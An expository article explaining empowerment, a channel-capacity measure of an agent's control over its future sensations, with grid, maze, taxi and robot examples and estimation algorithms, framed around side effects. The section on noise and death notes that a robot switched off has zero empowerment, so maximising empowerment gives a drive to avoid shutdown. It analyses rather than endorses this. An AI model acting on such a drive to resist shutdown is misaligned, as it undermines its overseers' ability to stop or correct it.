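# Empowerment as an objective for agents, and whether maximising it conflicts with avoiding disruption

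## Agents, information and intrinsic motivation

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent could influence what it will later sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it as a general-purpose objective in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), because an animal or a robot with no particular task can still prefer situations in which it could do many different things. They defined it as the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings, and summed up the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Researchers have since built agents that follow this advice in mazes, block worlds and pole-balancing tasks.

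An agent whose only objective is to keep its options open could either preserve its surroundings or rearrange them. A household robot with this objective and no task might be in a room with a vase on a shelf, a half-finished jigsaw on the table and boxes stacked in front of the door, all belonging to other people. Breaking the vase would rule out every future in which it is whole, so the robot has a reason to leave it alone. But the boxes block its way to the rest of the house, and the jigsaw covers a surface it could use, so it also has reasons to move things. The objective alone does not determine what the robot will do. This matters to designers because of side effects, which are changes an agent causes that its task does not require. If an agent has no task, every change it causes is a side effect.

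### The perception-action loop

To make the question precise, Klyubin and his co-authors split the system into three variables. S is the state of the agent's sensor, A is the state of its actuator (whatever it acts with), and R is the rest of the system, including the environment. At each time step t, the world Rₜ determines the sensor reading Sₜ, perhaps with some noise. The agent chooses an action Aₜ based on that reading. The action and Rₜ together produce the next world state, Rₜ₊₁, which produces the next reading, Sₜ₊₁. The tutorial *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) adds a fourth variable for agents with a memory, so that an action can also depend on what the agent sensed earlier.

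The vase, the jigsaw and the boxes are all part of R. The robot has access to R only through S, so an object matters to the robot only to the extent that some sensor reading depends on it.

Most work on learning agents describes the same loop as a Markov decision process. It has five ingredients:

- a set of states s, each a full description of the situation;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
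- a reward r, a number that the agent receives at each step and that depends on the state and the action;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the reward the agent can expect from there onwards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, averaged over chance. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy achieves. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. The sensor often shows the agent only part of the state, but if it shows everything, the sensor reading and the state coincide.

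A designer who wants the robot to avoid breaking the vase would normally include that in its reward. This robot has no such reward, so its preferences have to come from somewhere else.

### Intrinsic motivation

The phrase "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) quotes Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who define it as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". For artificial agents, the term covers any drive that the agent computes from its own situation rather than from an externally set task reward. According to the 2014 paper, a good formal version should not depend on a task, and the agent should be able to compute it from its own sensor readings and model of the world. It should also apply to many kinds of body without outside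 tuning, yet give different results for different bodies.

The case for such drives is evolutionary. An animal that touches fire draws back because it feels pain, without having to work out how the burn would affect its survival, a calculation it could never carry out. Salge and his co-authors hypothesise that a wish to be prepared may work in the same way, though they say the work so far does not settle this. Asked whether it is better to own a corkscrew, most people would say yes at once, with no bottle in sight and without comparing whole lives with and without one. People likewise prefer to be rich, healthy and free, although poverty, illness and prison would also offer new experiences. The authors also note that a drive can spread because it helps on average and still reliably produce harmful behaviour in some circumstances. The argument concerns benefits to the organism itself and does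 not address how its neighbours fare.

Curiosity is the best-known alternative to empowerment. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's models of artificial curiosity, an agent earns internal reward when it finds something new that it can learn, and loses interest in both pure noise and what it can already predict. Other proposals reward an agent for tasks that are hard but not overwhelming, or for behaviour whose past carries much information about its future. All of these rewards depend on what the agent has done and learned. Empowerment instead ranks states by what the agent could do next from each of them, whatever its history. A curious robot might take the jigsaw apart to see how the pieces fit and then lose interest in it. A robot that maximises empowerment has a reason to prefer some arrangements of the room to others even when it has nothing left to learn, but it has no reason to explore if it already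 has plenty of options.

### Older ideas of keeping options open

Klyubin and his co-authors started from homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep "essential variables" such as body temperature, blood sugar and acidity within bounds. Homeostasis gives an organism a direction to move in at every moment. The mechanism is the same in every organism, but the list of variables had to evolve separately for each kind of animal. The researchers wanted a quantity that would guide behaviour as locally as homeostasis does without needing such a list.

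They found a model in board games. In Othello, two players place discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them to their own colour, and whoever has the most discs at the end wins. Taking as many discs as possible on every move is a bad strategy. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, which describes Paul Rosenbloom's program Iago, gives a tournament game against The Moor, a program that played this way. After thirty moves The Moor led by 32 discs to 2. But it had lost its mobility, the freedom to choose among moves, so Iago could force it into one bad move after another, and Iago won 51 to 13. An earlier version of Iago had lost the same way to Hiroshi Inoue, then the world champion, who made six moves in a row while the program had no legal move.

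Two details of this analysis are relevant to the robot in the room. First, a simple count of moves is misleading, because a player can have many moves that are all terrible. Second, the strategic advice is to maximise one's own mobility and minimise the opponent's, and Klyubin and his co-authors adopted only the first part. In a contest, though, restricting the opponent is often the surest way to protect one's own freedom.

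A third ancestor of empowerment is the psychologist James J. Gibson's account of perception. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a 1979 book chapter, Gibson calls what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill", its affordances. These are physical facts, but they are relative to a body. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, and knee height differs between a child and an adult. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Empowerment is also relative to the agent, since it describes a place by what a particular agent can do there and perceive itself doing. Gibson also gives a human example of the disruption feared from the robot. People have cleared, levelled and paved the earth to change what it affords them, making life easier for themselves but harder for most other animals.

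The best-known slogan came from Heinz von Foerster, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Von Foerster (1973), in *On Constructing a Reality*, ended a lecture to designers with an ethical imperative, "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Later writers on empowerment quote the line as a forerunner, usually without the argument before it. Von Foerster had argued that the nervous system constructs what we perceive, which invites the objection that each person then lives alone in a private world. He answered with a man in a bowler hat who believes that he alone is real. The man imagines other figures much like himself, any of whom could believe the same, and the claims fail once two such figures meet. Von Foerster conceded that nothing forces the man to accept this reasoning, but whoever accepts it must give up being the centre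 of the universe. The imperative follows directly from that conclusion. It does not specify whose choices should increase, but increasing only one's own fits poorly with an argument against self-centredness.

Von Foerster later said in an interview that he should have addressed the rule to himself, as "Heinz, act always", so that it would not become a sermon to others. The designer Paul Pangaro, in *Invitation to Recursioning*, adds that von Foerster disliked the word "options" because it suggests a heap of arbitrary variants. A measure in bits counts such variants, since it depends on how many outcomes an agent can tell apart and bring about, with no extra weight for those that anyone wants.

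### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Three quantities from information theory, the field that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, turn "having options" into a number. The first is entropy, the uncertainty about a random variable X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all values x that X can take, and p(x) is the probability of each. The logarithm to base 2 makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the uncertainty about a second variable Y that remains, on average, once X is known:

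H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

Here the outer sum runs over the values of X and the inner sum over those of Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two uncertainties:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Mutual information measures how many bits, on average, observing one variable provides about another. Let X be an agent's action and Y what the agent senses afterwards. Their mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y | X). The entropy H(Y) is large when many different outcomes are possible, and H(Y | X) is large when the outcome remains uncertain even once the action is known. A lamp that flickers at random, regardless of its switch, has high entropy but shares no information with the switch. Subtracting H(Y | X) removes this noise, so an agent gains nothing by this measure from random variation in its surroundings. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) makes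 the same point about empowerment, which counts the variety an agent can produce by intentional control and excludes variety produced by chance.

A channel is the rule p(y | x) that gives the probability of each output for each input. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities achieves:

C = max I(X; Y), over all distributions p(x)

The maximisation holds the channel fixed and varies only how often the sender uses each input.

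Take a switch with two positions, "on" and "off", wired to a lamp that does the opposite of what the user intends 10% of the time. Suppose the user picks each position half the time. The lamp is then on half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once the position is known, the remaining doubt is that of a 10% chance, H(0.1) for short:

H(0.1) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

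The switch therefore carries 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits. No other pattern of use carries more, because the doubt stays at 0.47 bits whatever the user does, and H(Y) cannot exceed 1 bit for a lamp with two states. So the capacity is 0.53 bits, the same figure that MacKay (2003) gives in *Introduction to Information Theory* for a disk drive that corrupts one stored bit in ten. Capacity is a long-run rate. Shannon proved that, over many uses and with suitable coding, a sender can send messages at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired.

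The same switch shows how capacity differs from mutual information. If a user chooses "on" nine times out of ten, the mutual information between the user's choice and the lamp's state is only about 0.21 bits, and if the user never touches the switch, it is zero. The capacity is 0.53 bits in both cases, because it depends on the wiring and not on the user's behaviour. Capacity also doesn't measure whether the lamp does what the user intends. If the lamp always did the opposite, the capacity would be a full bit, because the user would have as much control as with a switch that always worked. At 50% errors, the capacity would be zero.

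Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish causes from effects. If an agent opens an umbrella whenever it sees dark clouds, its action shares much information with the rain it senses ten minutes later, but only because the clouds caused both. Klyubin and his co-authors observed that channel capacity is different, because it assumes a sender with complete control over the input. If the agent instead opens its umbrella at random, whatever the weather, its action shares no information with the later rain, and the capacity of that channel is zero.

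The formula does not guarantee this by itself. If the probabilities of rain come from a record of the agent's usual behaviour, maximising over the input can give a positive number that means nothing. The channel has to consist of the probabilities that hold when someone intervenes and sets the action. The 2013 introduction takes this interventionist notion of cause from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and requires that the link between action and sensor not come from a common cause or from the sensor's influence on the action. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, meet the requirement by removing the arrow from sensor to action and letting an independent random source choose the actions. They compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying its body, the "empty shell" that is left. The calculation therefore ignores the agent's habits, and a robot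 that could reach the vase but never does gets the same number, in the same state, as one that is about to knock it over.

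## What empowerment is

In symbols, the definition that Klyubin and colleagues gave in 2005 is

E = max I(Aⁿₜ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all distributions p(aⁿₜ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the horizon, the number of actions the agent takes before the resulting sensor reading counts.
- Aⁿₜ is the sequence of those actions, (Aₜ, Aₜ₊₁, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁), starting at time t.
- Sₜ₊ₙ is the single sensor reading after the last action. Readings along the way do not count.
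- p(aⁿₜ) gives the probability of choosing each possible sequence.
- I(Aⁿₜ; Sₜ₊ₙ) is the mutual information between the sequence and the reading, in bits.

The channel consists of the probabilities p(sₜ₊ₙ | aⁿₜ) of each sensor reading after each sequence of actions. These depend on the agent's starting situation, so every state r of the world has its own empowerment, E(r), which an agent can use to compare states. If an agent has a hundred actions but senses the same thing after each of them, it has no control and its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two situations, and can tell them apart, its empowerment is one bit.

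In this definition the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and carries it out without consulting its sensors until the end, which engineers call open-loop control. In the closed-loop version, each action may depend on what the agent has sensed so far. Abel, Bowling and colleagues, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), credit this version to Philippe Capdepuy, who replaced mutual information with directed information. Directed information is the sum, over all steps, of the information that the actions so far give about the next sensor reading beyond what earlier readings already gave. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) that closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because an agent that can react can also follow a fixed sequence.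 Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most scenarios, and most of the early calculations are open-loop.

### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, the formula reduces to a count. Mutual information is H(S) − H(S | A), and the second term is zero because the sequence settles the outcome. The agent only has to make H(S) as large as possible. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can arrange this by picking one sequence for each outcome and choosing among those sequences at random. If it can reach N different sensor states, each then has probability 1/N, and

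E = log₂ N

Klyubin and his co-authors illustrated this with an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step it moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays put, and its sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach every cell that is at most n moves away. There are 4 cells at distance 1, 8 at distance 2 and 4k at distance k, so with the starting cell the total is

1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1

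The agent can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. The agent has 5⁵ = 3,125 five-step sequences to choose from, but most end in the same cell as some other sequence.

The researchers then placed a box on one cell. They varied whether the agent could push it and whether the sensor reported its position, and calculated five-step empowerment for every starting cell around it:

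| | Agent senses only its own position | Agent also senses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

An agent that walks into a fixed box stays where it is. If it starts directly west of the box, it cannot reach three of the 61 cells it could reach without the box. These are the box's own cell and the cells four and five places east of the agent's starting point, which are out of range because going round the box takes two extra moves. The agent can still reach 58 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 58, or 5.86 bits. Sensing the box doesn't change this, because the box never moves.

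When the agent walks into a pushable box, the box slides ahead of it. The agent can still reach 61 cells, but it can reach many of them with the box in more than one place. If the agent senses the box, each combination of agent and box positions counts as a separate outcome. From a cell next to the box there are 179 combinations, which gives an empowerment of 7.48 bits. Empowerment is highest in the box's own cell, at 7.79 bits (221 combinations), but this value applies only to an agent that starts there, because an agent walking into the cell would push the box away. If the agent cannot sense the box, its empowerment is the same as on an empty grid.

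Klyubin and his co-authors called the visible, pushable box "an extra reservoir for empowerment". The household robot from the previous section would treat a box too heavy to push as an obstacle, and a box it can see and push as a resource worth staying near. The same formula covers both cases without a special term for boxes.

### Potential and actual influence

The agent does not have to touch the box to have any of these empowerment values. An agent standing next to a pushable box on the open grid has 7.48 bits. If it pushes the box one cell, it is next to the box again and still has 7.48 bits. Maximising five-step empowerment would bring the agent to the box but give it no reason to prefer pushing to standing still.

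In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish having control from exerting it. Their example is a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. Potential empowerment is the quantity defined above, the most control the agent could exert from a state. A robot that maximises it climbs to the top and stays there, because from the top it could go down any side. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy the agent follows. A robot that maximises this runs down the hill, in a direction that depends on which learned skill it is using. Potential empowerment is the largest effective empowerment attainable from the same starting point. Unqualified, "empowerment" usually means the potential kind, but researchers who train agents to learn skills often maximise the effective kind and do not always say which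 they mean.

The maximisation in the formula produces a probability distribution over action sequences. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this distribution as "a device for scoring the state", but it is easy to mistake for the agent's behaviour. In the simplest scheme, an agent that maximises empowerment calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next and moves to the one with the highest. If the agent instead acted on the distribution, it would reach each of the 61 cells on the open grid with equal probability. Next to the pushable box, all 179 combinations would be equally likely. The box has moved in 121 of them, so the agent would shift it about two times in three.

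### What the agent can sense

Empowerment leaves out everything the agent cannot perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explained why in a companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). Whether two actions have the same result depends on what one observes. A reader can turn a page with either hand and end up at the same page, but will feel a different hand move. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of this, directly or indirectly, they will never know about that control, and it adds nothing to their empowerment.

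The more the sensor misses, the more control can go uncounted. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) compares an agent's capacity to determine the state of the world with its capacity to determine what it observes. The first can exceed the second by at most the greatest uncertainty about the state that could remain after the observation. When the agent is next to an invisible box that it can push, it can produce 179 states of the world but can tell only 61 apart, a difference of 1.55 bits.

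Such an agent could push the box across the grid without changing its own empowerment. If a designer gives the household robot no way to sense the jigsaw, the robot gains no empowerment by taking the jigsaw apart, but it also has no reason to walk around it.

A richer sensor can also pick up distinctions that do not matter. In one case Csaky constructs, an agent that maximises empowerment chooses to control a distractor, which has many settings irrelevant to the agent's task, and never learns the hidden fact it needed to know.

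### What the agent knows at the start

The grid figures are for an agent that knows where it and the box are. Suppose that half of all rooms have a normal light switch and half have a reversed one. An agent that does not know which kind of room it is in has zero empowerment, because the light comes on half the time whichever switch position it chooses. Once it knows, it has one bit of empowerment in either kind of room.

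Salge and colleagues call the first figure context-free empowerment. It uses a single channel, averaged over all the states in which the agent might start. State-dependent empowerment uses the true state r, and its average over states is E(R) = Σ p(r) E(r). In between is contextual empowerment, E(K), for an agent that knows only some context, for example that it is north of a landmark. The three always satisfy

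E(free) ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

Knowledge therefore never lowers empowerment on average, although it can in a particular case, such as when an agent learns that its switch is disconnected. The review *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* notes that an agent needs some context before empowerment can guide its choices. Context-free empowerment is one number for all situations, so the agent cannot use it to rank them.

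In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues tested whether a useful context could come from a robot's own data. A Sony AIBO, a dog-shaped robot, lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, a thousand times. An infra-red sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front. The experimenters put a book there about half the time, which changed how tilting affected the reading. They then ran an evolutionary search for a two-state memory, updated only from the robot's actions and readings, that maximised contextual empowerment. Where knowing about the book would have raised empowerment significantly, the search tended to find memories that raised it nearly as much, because their state reflected whether the book was there. Empowerment varied with how finely the researchers divided up the data. The maximum was 2.03 bits for context-free empowerment, and 2.15 bits with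 either the evolved memory or direct knowledge of the book.

### Noise and death

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment under uncertain outcomes as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states the agent can bring about, rather than of a simple count. It is highest when no two actions can lead to the same state, and it falls as the actions' possible outcomes overlap. The faulty lamp switch from the previous section, with a capacity of 0.53 bits, gives its user 2^0.53 ≈ 1.4 effective options instead of two.

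Jung and his co-authors calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits, or roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes, and was higher in the centre than in the corners. A waiting passenger raised it at the pick-up point and in cells up to two steps away. Once the passenger was in the taxi, the same happened around the destination, although the researchers had specified no fare and no instruction to deliver anyone. The passenger has the same effect as the pushable box because the taxi can move the passenger and sense the result.

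Noise also gives an agent a reason to prefer places where its actions have dependable results. People can add noise. If someone might move the boxes while the household robot is pushing them, the robot has less control over where they end up.

A dead agent has zero empowerment if the model represents death suitably. Klyubin and his co-authors suggested assuming that all actions have the same effect once a predator has eaten the agent, which leaves only one outcome, and log₂ 1 = 0. Salge and colleagues conclude that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid death. A robot also has zero empowerment if someone has switched it off for longer than the horizon, or has shut it in a place where nothing it does has any effect it can sense.

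The drive also has finite strength. Suppose a predator on the open grid kills the agent within five steps with probability 1/4, whatever the agent does. The channel then loses a quarter of its messages, and its capacity falls to ¾ × 5.93 ≈ 4.45 bits. At the same risk, 240 reachable outcomes instead of 61 would bring the capacity back to 5.93 bits, so an agent that maximised empowerment would be indifferent between safety with 61 outcomes and a one-in-four chance of death with 240.

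### The horizon

The definition does not fix the horizon n, which Klyubin and his co-authors described in 2008 as the main free variable of the model. Changing it can reverse an agent's ranking of two places. With one step, an agent can reach five cells from the centre of a locked room, three cells by three, but only three from the middle of a long corridor one cell wide. With five steps, it can reach all nine cells of the room, but eleven in the corridor.

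The 2005 paper maps a ten-by-ten maze at four horizons:

| Horizon | Least empowered cell | Most empowered cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits (2 cells reachable) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits (11 cells) | 5.52 bits (46 cells) |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits (about 23 cells) | 6.41 bits (85 cells) |

At one step, the map shows only how many walls surround each cell. At ten steps, it roughly shows how central each cell is, because cells with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. An agent can therefore learn something about the whole maze by calculating only ten steps ahead. Ji and colleagues proved a general link of this kind for a version of empowerment that uses the state at a random time instead of after exactly n steps. They showed that states with high empowerment, in this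 version, lie at the centre of the range of futures the agent can bring about.

Objects beyond the horizon don't affect an agent's empowerment, and even a nearby object may affect it only when the horizon is several steps long. With one step, an agent next to a visible, pushable box has five possible outcomes, the same as on the empty grid. With two steps it has 16 instead of 13, and with five it has 179 instead of 61. A short horizon can also make a worthwhile effort look like a loss of empowerment. A predator that chases its prey uses time and energy, which lowers its empowerment in the short term, but if it catches and eats the prey, it lives longer and can do more later.

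A very long horizon causes a different problem. If the agent has enough steps to get from any cell of the maze to any other, every cell has an empowerment of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, so empowerment gives no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-knowing and all-powerful agents see no structure in the world to guide them. A sensor that recorded every past action would have the same effect, since every action sequence would then produce a distinct reading from any starting point.

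The scores become equal only where the agent can undo its actions. In a finite, deterministic world where the agent can also stand still, two states have the same long-horizon empowerment if the agent can get from each to the other. If the household robot can push a box away and then push it back, both positions score the same. It cannot mend a vase, so breaking one that it can sense lowers its score at any sufficiently long horizon. A robot with such a horizon has a reason to avoid permanent damage, but none to leave the boxes where their owners put them. One of Alexander Turner's objections to empowerment is also the need to choose the horizon n. He and his co-authors proposed a different measure of power.

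### Evolving sensors and actuators

An agent could gain empowerment through a change in its body, as well as by moving to a better place. The 2008 paper explores this with simulated evolution. A source at the centre of an infinite grid emits a signal that weakens with distance, and the agent can take four steps of one cell each. Its sensor has up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around the agent, and reports only which one receives the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm added and removed detectors over 1,000 generations, selecting for four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each detector.

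The best sensor design depended on where the agent started. Up to 11 cells from the source, the detectors formed a compact blob, from which the agent could tell roughly where it was relative to the source. From 12 cells outwards, an arc of detectors did better, although it showed only the direction of the source. Nobody had programmed this change in design. In earlier runs reported in the companion paper, the evolved sensors gave 4.32 bits at the source, which is log₂ 20, the most that 20 detectors can provide. Twenty cells to the east, the best sensor gave 3.25 bits.

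When the researchers fixed the sensor and let the set of possible moves evolve, many different sets did equally well. Their explanation for the contrast is that the agent can choose its actions, and so make up for an awkward set of moves, but its sensors must take information from the environment in whatever form it comes. Klyubin and his co-authors doubt that living things measure empowerment directly. They suggest that it might guide evolution towards new abilities and, over time, turn into ordinary drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain.

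According to the companion paper, an agent can increase its empowerment by going where it has more control or by modifying its sensors and actuators. An agent that can move objects can also rearrange its surroundings. In 2014, Salge and colleagues gave agents in a simulated block world this ability.

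## Empowerment as an objective: how agents estimate and maximise it

Empowerment assigns a number to every state. To act on these numbers, an agent needs a rule for choosing actions based on them and a fast enough way to calculate or estimate them. Both affect what the agent does to its surroundings. Some rules only give it a reason to stand next to a box it could push, while others reward it for pushing the box. An estimator can overlook outcomes that require a long, exact series of actions.

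### From a number to a drive

The simplest rule is the one from the previous section, moving to the next state with the highest empowerment. Researchers call it greedy control. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent uses a model of its world to average over the states that each action could lead to:

a* = argmax Σ p(s′ | s, a) E(s′), over all actions a

It then observes the new state and repeats the calculation.

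A greedy agent stops at the first local peak in empowerment. Suppose a robot is at a position with an empowerment of 3 bits, and the only way to a position with 5 bits is through a doorway with 2 bits. The greedy robot stays where it is. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, list three other ways to use the same empowerment values.

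The agent can receive E(s) as a reward at every step and learn a policy that maximises the total, discounted by a factor γ. In the example, staying is worth 3/(1 − γ) and crossing is worth 2 + 5γ/(1 − γ), so the robot crosses if γ is above 1/3. Similarly, a robot trained this way could spend many steps clearing boxes from a door, even if its options shrank partway through.

A designer can also add a bonus to the task reward equal to the change in empowerment from one state to the next. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of this form, suitably discounted, does not change which policy is best for the task. The bonus still affects how quickly the agent learns.

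Finally, the agent can sample its actions from the distribution over action sequences that achieves the capacity. Mohamed and Rezende note that its behaviour then varies a great deal.

### Two meanings of "empowerment maximisation"

A policy cannot change the empowerment of a given state, which depends only on the available actions and the dynamics of the world. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that researchers nevertheless speak of training a policy to maximise empowerment. They may mean that the agent seeks states with high potential empowerment, or that it raises its effective empowerment. A common training reward mixes the two:

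r = log₂ p(s′ | s, a) − log₂ p(s′ | s)

The first term is high if the outcome was predictable from the action, and the second raises the reward if the outcome was hard to predict without knowing the action. The average of r over the agent's behaviour in a state equals the mutual information between action and outcome under the agent's own policy.

Suppose an agent can turn a lamp on or off with a reliable switch. If it picks between the two positions at random with equal probability, it receives a reward r of log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit per step. If it always leaves the lamp off, it receives zero. An agent trained on r therefore has to keep using the switch, whereas an agent that seeks high capacity only needs to be near it.

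Belikov warns that an agent maximising empowerment might spend all its time flipping a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and each setting looks different. An agent with a notebook might fill it with random symbols. Belikov thinks changing the agent is unlikely to solve this problem and proposes changing the environment instead. If every action used up energy and a tired agent's movements became erratic, the agent would have to leave its favoured object to recharge. Other agents could also disturb it or compete for the object. These are proposals for experiments, and adding other agents can fail if they settle into separate territories, each with its own object.

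### Blahut–Arimoto iteration

The standard exact method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It assumes that the agent knows the probability of every outcome for every action sequence. It starts with equal probabilities for all sequences and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how likely each outcome is overall, given the current probabilities of the sequences.
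2. For each sequence a, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], which measures in bits how much its outcomes differ from the overall mixture.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2^d(a), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The average of d(a) is the mutual information, which rises towards the capacity. Probability shifts from sequences whose outcomes are already common to sequences with distinctive outcomes.

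As an example, suppose a robot can either wait, which leaves a box where it is, or push, which moves the box half the time. With equal probabilities, the box moves a quarter of the time, so

d(wait) = log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415

d(push) = ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) ≈ 0.208

Waiting has the more distinctive outcome because it never moves the box. The iteration therefore shifts probability from pushing to waiting:

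| Updates | Probability of pushing | d(wait) | d(push) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

At the limit, both actions are equally distinctive and no further shift helps. The capacity is 0.322 bits, or 1.25 effective options.

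Equal probabilities would have given almost the same answer in this example, but Jung and colleagues show why that shortcut is unsafe. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one outcome and the last leads to another, equal probabilities give about 0.08 bits, although the agent's empowerment is 1 bit because it can choose between two outcomes. The error grows with the horizon if the world contains a trap. In one state of a small example in their paper, the agent has two effective options at every horizon from one step to five, but the equal-probability estimate falls from 2 to 1.14 because a growing share of the possible action sequences end in the trap.

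The algorithm's weakness is the amount of computation it needs. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten steps. The number of states grows as fast when there are objects to move, because each arrangement of them is a different state. If the states are black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ of them.

### Sampling action sequences

To compute its empowerment in a deterministic world, an agent only has to count the states it can reach. Mohamed and Rezende show that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm then finishes after one update. It gives each action sequence a weight of 1/m, where m is the number of sequences that end in the same state, so the weights add up to the number of reachable states.

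If there are too many sequences to list, the agent can simulate a random sample of them and take the logarithm of the number of different end states. This never overestimates empowerment, but it tends to miss states that few sequences reach. On the open grid from the previous section, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps. Only one of the 3,125 sequences leads to the cell five steps east, so a random sample of 1,000 sequences misses that cell about 73% of the time. On average, such a sample finds about 55 of the 61 cells and gives an estimate of 5.8 bits instead of the true 5.93.

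The error is small here because few cells are missing. It matters more for outcomes that depend on a long, exact series of actions, such as stacking boxes into a staircase. A sampled estimate can miss most of these outcomes, so it gives the agent less reason to prepare for them than exact empowerment would.

Counting end states also fails in a noisy world. If a lamp flickers at random, the sample would contain two end states, and the agent would count the difference as something it controls.

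### Gaussian channels

A robot arm or a pendulum has infinitely many possible positions. If its movements are exactly predictable and its sensors are perfect, each action has a different result. Empowerment is then at its maximum in almost every state, so it cannot guide the agent. If the actions can also vary continuously, empowerment is infinite. Belikov adds that an agent with unrestricted continuous actions could increase its score by making larger movements. Researchers therefore assume some noise and limit the size or power of the actions.

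Jung and colleagues kept a finite list of actions and assumed that the outcome of each sequence follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution around a predicted value. Blahut–Arimoto then works as before, except that the agent estimates each d(a) by drawing random outcomes from these distributions. They set the amount of noise for each task by trial and error, since too little makes all outcomes look distinct and too much makes them all look alike.

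*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, by Stas Tiomkin and co-authors, avoids listing sequences altogether. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* assumes that the agent's actions are weak and the noise is small and Gaussian. The calculation first follows the path that the system would take if the agent did nothing. It then works out how much a small push at each moment would change the final state, and collects these sensitivities in a matrix. From the matrix come a few independent directions in which the agent can influence the outcome, each with a gain ρᵢ that is larger the more strongly the system responds. Empowerment becomes

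C = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), subject to Σ σᵢ = P

Here P is the total power of the agent's actions, and σᵢ is the share that goes into direction i. Engineers solve this problem by "water-filling", which gives more power to more responsive directions and none to those below a threshold. With gains of 4 and 1 and a total power of 1, the best split is 0.875 and 0.125, and the capacity is 1.17 bits. With half the power, the agent should put all of it into the first direction, and the capacity is 0.79 bits.

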